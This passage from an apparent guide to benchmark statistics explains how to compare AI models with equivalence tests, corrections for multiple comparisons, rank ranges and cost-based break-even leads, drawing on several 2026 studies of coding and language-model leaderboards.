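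The 0.07 figure applies only to that judge, its rubrics and the models in the study. A rubric that gives failed patches more partial credit would compress the scores, so the same ten-point difference in solve rate might appear as a score gap of 0.04. Another judge might favour different models, and a new model may write code in a style that the judge overrates more than any in the study. Faros repeats its audit whenever it changes the judge, the prompt, the scoring method or the model that writes the rubrics.

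Evaluators with a similar judge can use failed patches to roughly bound how far its bias shifts the gap between two models. If the judge scores correct patches from different models alike, its bias affects the averages only in proportion to how often the models fail. In Faros's comparison of four current systems, average scores for patches that passed no tests differed by up to 0.10 between systems. Those systems failed 32% to 42% of their tasks, so a bias of 0.10 on every failure would shift the gap between two of them by 0.03 to 0.04.

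### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two models are equally good, even if the tests are perfect. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which compares coding agents on 100 engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, with a paired 95% interval from −1.4 to +9.7. The data are consistent with no difference, but also with a nine-point lead for Claude Opus 5.5.

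Statisticians use equivalence tests to rule out such leads. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, traces the method to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The usual version, two one-sided tests, has three steps:

1. Before the evaluation, choose a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the gap between the models.
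3. Call the models equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin on both sides of zero.

The interval is 90% because each end serves as a separate test with a 5% risk of error. One test rules out a large lead for the first model, and the other a large lead for the second.

The next table applies a margin of ±2 points to pairs of models whose test results differ on 17% of tasks, as A's and B's did in the earlier 500-task comparison.

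| Tasks | Measured gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0 | −3.6 to 3.6 | −3.0 to 3.0 | Undecided |
| 500 | 3.0 | −0.6 to 6.6 | 0.0 to 6.0 | Undecided |
| 5,000 | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.1 | 2.0 to 4.0 | Different |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | −0.6 to 1.6 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Equivalent, with a small real difference |

Identical scores on 500 tasks are not enough to call these models tied, because either could still be up to 3 points better. Models with equal scores can also behave differently. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the original and compressed models got different questions right.

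In the last row, the gap is statistically significant but too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the study's margin of ±10. An evaluator should call such results equivalent and still publish the gap, since a reader with a stricter standard may disagree.

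#### Choosing the margin in advance

If evaluators could choose the margin after seeing the results, they could declare any two models equivalent. For A's 3-point lead on 500 tasks, a margin of ±6.1 points would be wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls a margin chosen this way an exclusion bound. The bound correctly shows which gaps the data rule out, but it doesn't show that the remaining gaps are negligible.

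*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) advises researchers to base the equivalence margin on the smallest difference that would change a decision, and to justify it openly. Few developers do this. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

Narrow margins require large benchmarks. If the models really are equally good, an 80% chance of showing it takes:

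**number of tasks = (1.645 + 1.282)² × share of tasks with different results / margin²**

The second number is 1.282 rather than the 0.84 used for detecting a gap, because chance can push the interval past the margin on either side. For A and B, a margin of ±2 points requires about 3,640 tasks, and a margin of ±1 point requires four times as many. With 500 tasks, the narrowest practical margin is ±5.4 points.

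Singh's published tables understate the number of questions needed. They use 0.84, which gives only a 60% chance of showing equivalence. For a margin of ±2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they list 2,164 questions, but the number should be about 3,000.

Raw judged scores make equivalence harder to show, because a biased judge can also hide a real difference. In the earlier example, the judge gave the same score to A and to a model that was 8 points worse. Two models can be shown to be equivalent only if the judged gap, the sampling margin and the bound on judge error add up to less than J times the equivalence margin. With a J of 0.6 and an equivalence margin of ±5 points, the total must be below 3 points. If the bound on judge error alone is 4 points, judging more tasks cannot show that the models are tied.

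### Comparisons among many models

A significance test at the 0.05 level finds a false difference in 5% of comparisons between equally good models. A leaderboard of ten equally good models has 45 pairs, so testing every pair would produce two or three false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19% of cases.

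Holm's correction keeps the risk of any false difference at 5% or less. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. If it passes, the evaluator divides by one fewer for the next p-value, and so on until one fails. That comparison and all those after it count as not significant. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, give these results:

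| Comparison | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z | 0.010 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 | Yes |
| X and Y | 0.028 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | No |
| Y and Z | 0.70 | – | No |

X's lead over Y would have been significant if the evaluator had tested only that pair. The simpler Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.017 for every comparison. It gives the same protection against false positives but can miss differences that Holm's method finds.

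Mandujano Reyes also compared six older open models on the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards, with either method. One of those three was borderline, because in a different but equally defensible analysis its p-value was 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

The effect is larger on longer leaderboards. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested all 435 pairs among the top thirty submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which date from 2025 or earlier. Of these pairs, 194 differed significantly before correction and 41 after Holm's correction. None of the 29 pairs of adjacent submissions differed significantly, even before correction.

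The top ten submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. Removing tasks that don't separate the leading submissions more than doubled the spread of scores among the top thirty, from 8.8 points to 18.7. But it didn't separate any submissions ranked next to each other, because a paired test already ignores tasks on which two models agree.

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Wei-Jung Huang gave each software project equal weight and reached a similar result for the top ten. Huang named a winner only if the gap was at least 2 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs, 39 had no clear winner, five had a stable winner, and the remaining pair's result depended on the weighting. When Huang widened the intervals to cover all 45 comparisons at once, every interval included zero. The 39 unresolved pairs aren't necessarily ties, since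 the study didn't test for equivalence.

Huang notes that a developer who decides in advance to compare one new model with the current one can use an ordinary interval. But anyone who picks the best model on a leaderboard has implicitly compared it with all the others and should correct for those comparisons.

### Rank ranges instead of single ranks

A leaderboard can publish a range of plausible ranks for each model. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds these ranges from pairwise tests with Holm's correction. A model's best plausible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst plausible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If two of ten models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, its plausible ranks run from third to fifth.

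The range of ranks a model could hold depends on what the evaluator treats as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on MMLU, with many wordings of each prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, each model had a single rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, to allow for new subjects, the ranges overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth.

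In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from SWE-bench Verified and re-ranked 173 submissions on each draw. The two leaders, tied at 79.2% on the full benchmark, each had an 80% rank range of first to sixth. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed submission came first in 26.4%.

Xu and colleagues also estimate that the leaders' score is 0.9 points too high. When a model ranks first among many close ones, both luck and ability have probably contributed to its score. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

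Some leaderboards sort models into tiers instead, which are easier to read but depend on arbitrary rules. Model X may be indistinguishable from Y, and Y from Z, even though X is significantly better than Z, so Y could belong with either. Liu and colleagues found three tiers among the top thirty models without Holm's correction and two with it. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by how fast their code runs, calls a model a tied leader if no other model significantly beats it. One of its competitions has only 10 problems, so a model can share the lead there simply because the significance tests have little power to detect a better one.

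### Choosing between models that the evidence can't separate

A buyer may object that "undecided" is no help, since they have to choose a model anyway. But a buyer doesn't need to know which model is better, only whether the better one is worth its price. The lead that would justify a more expensive model is:

**break-even lead = extra cost per task / cost of a failure**

Suppose A costs 8 cents more per task than B and leads by 3 points on 500 tasks, with an interval from −0.6 to 6.6. If each failure costs the buyer $1, A must lead by 8 points to justify its higher price. That is above the whole interval, so the buyer should choose B, even though A may well be the better model. If each failure costs $40, a lead of 0.2 points is enough, and A is the better choice on current evidence.

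At $4 per failure, the break-even lead is 2 points, which is inside the interval. Choosing A would save 4 cents per task if the measured lead is right, but lose about 10 cents per task if the true lead is at the bottom of the interval. Over 10,000 tasks, that loss would be about $1,000, so further testing isn't worth more than that. A buyer who works out the break-even lead before the evaluation can also use it as the equivalence margin.

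Huang gives a real example from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, where none of the six pairings of four systems had a clear winner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, but once Huang counted running costs, o4-mini was the better choice for any buyer who valued a successful conversation at less than about $19.50.

Speed and the cost of switching can also decide the choice. A company that already uses B has to rewrite prompts and retrain staff to adopt A, so it can reasonably demand stronger evidence than a company choosing for the first time. Buyers can also measure price and speed directly, without a judge. Liu and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers a few tiers of models, with the cost and response time of each, instead of a ranked list.

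Models that are close overall may still differ on a particular buyer's work. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that rankings based on human preferences changed with the length and subject of the prompt. It recommends reserving a type of request for one model only when the data clearly show that model is better at it. For other requests, the buyer can use whichever model is cheaper or faster.
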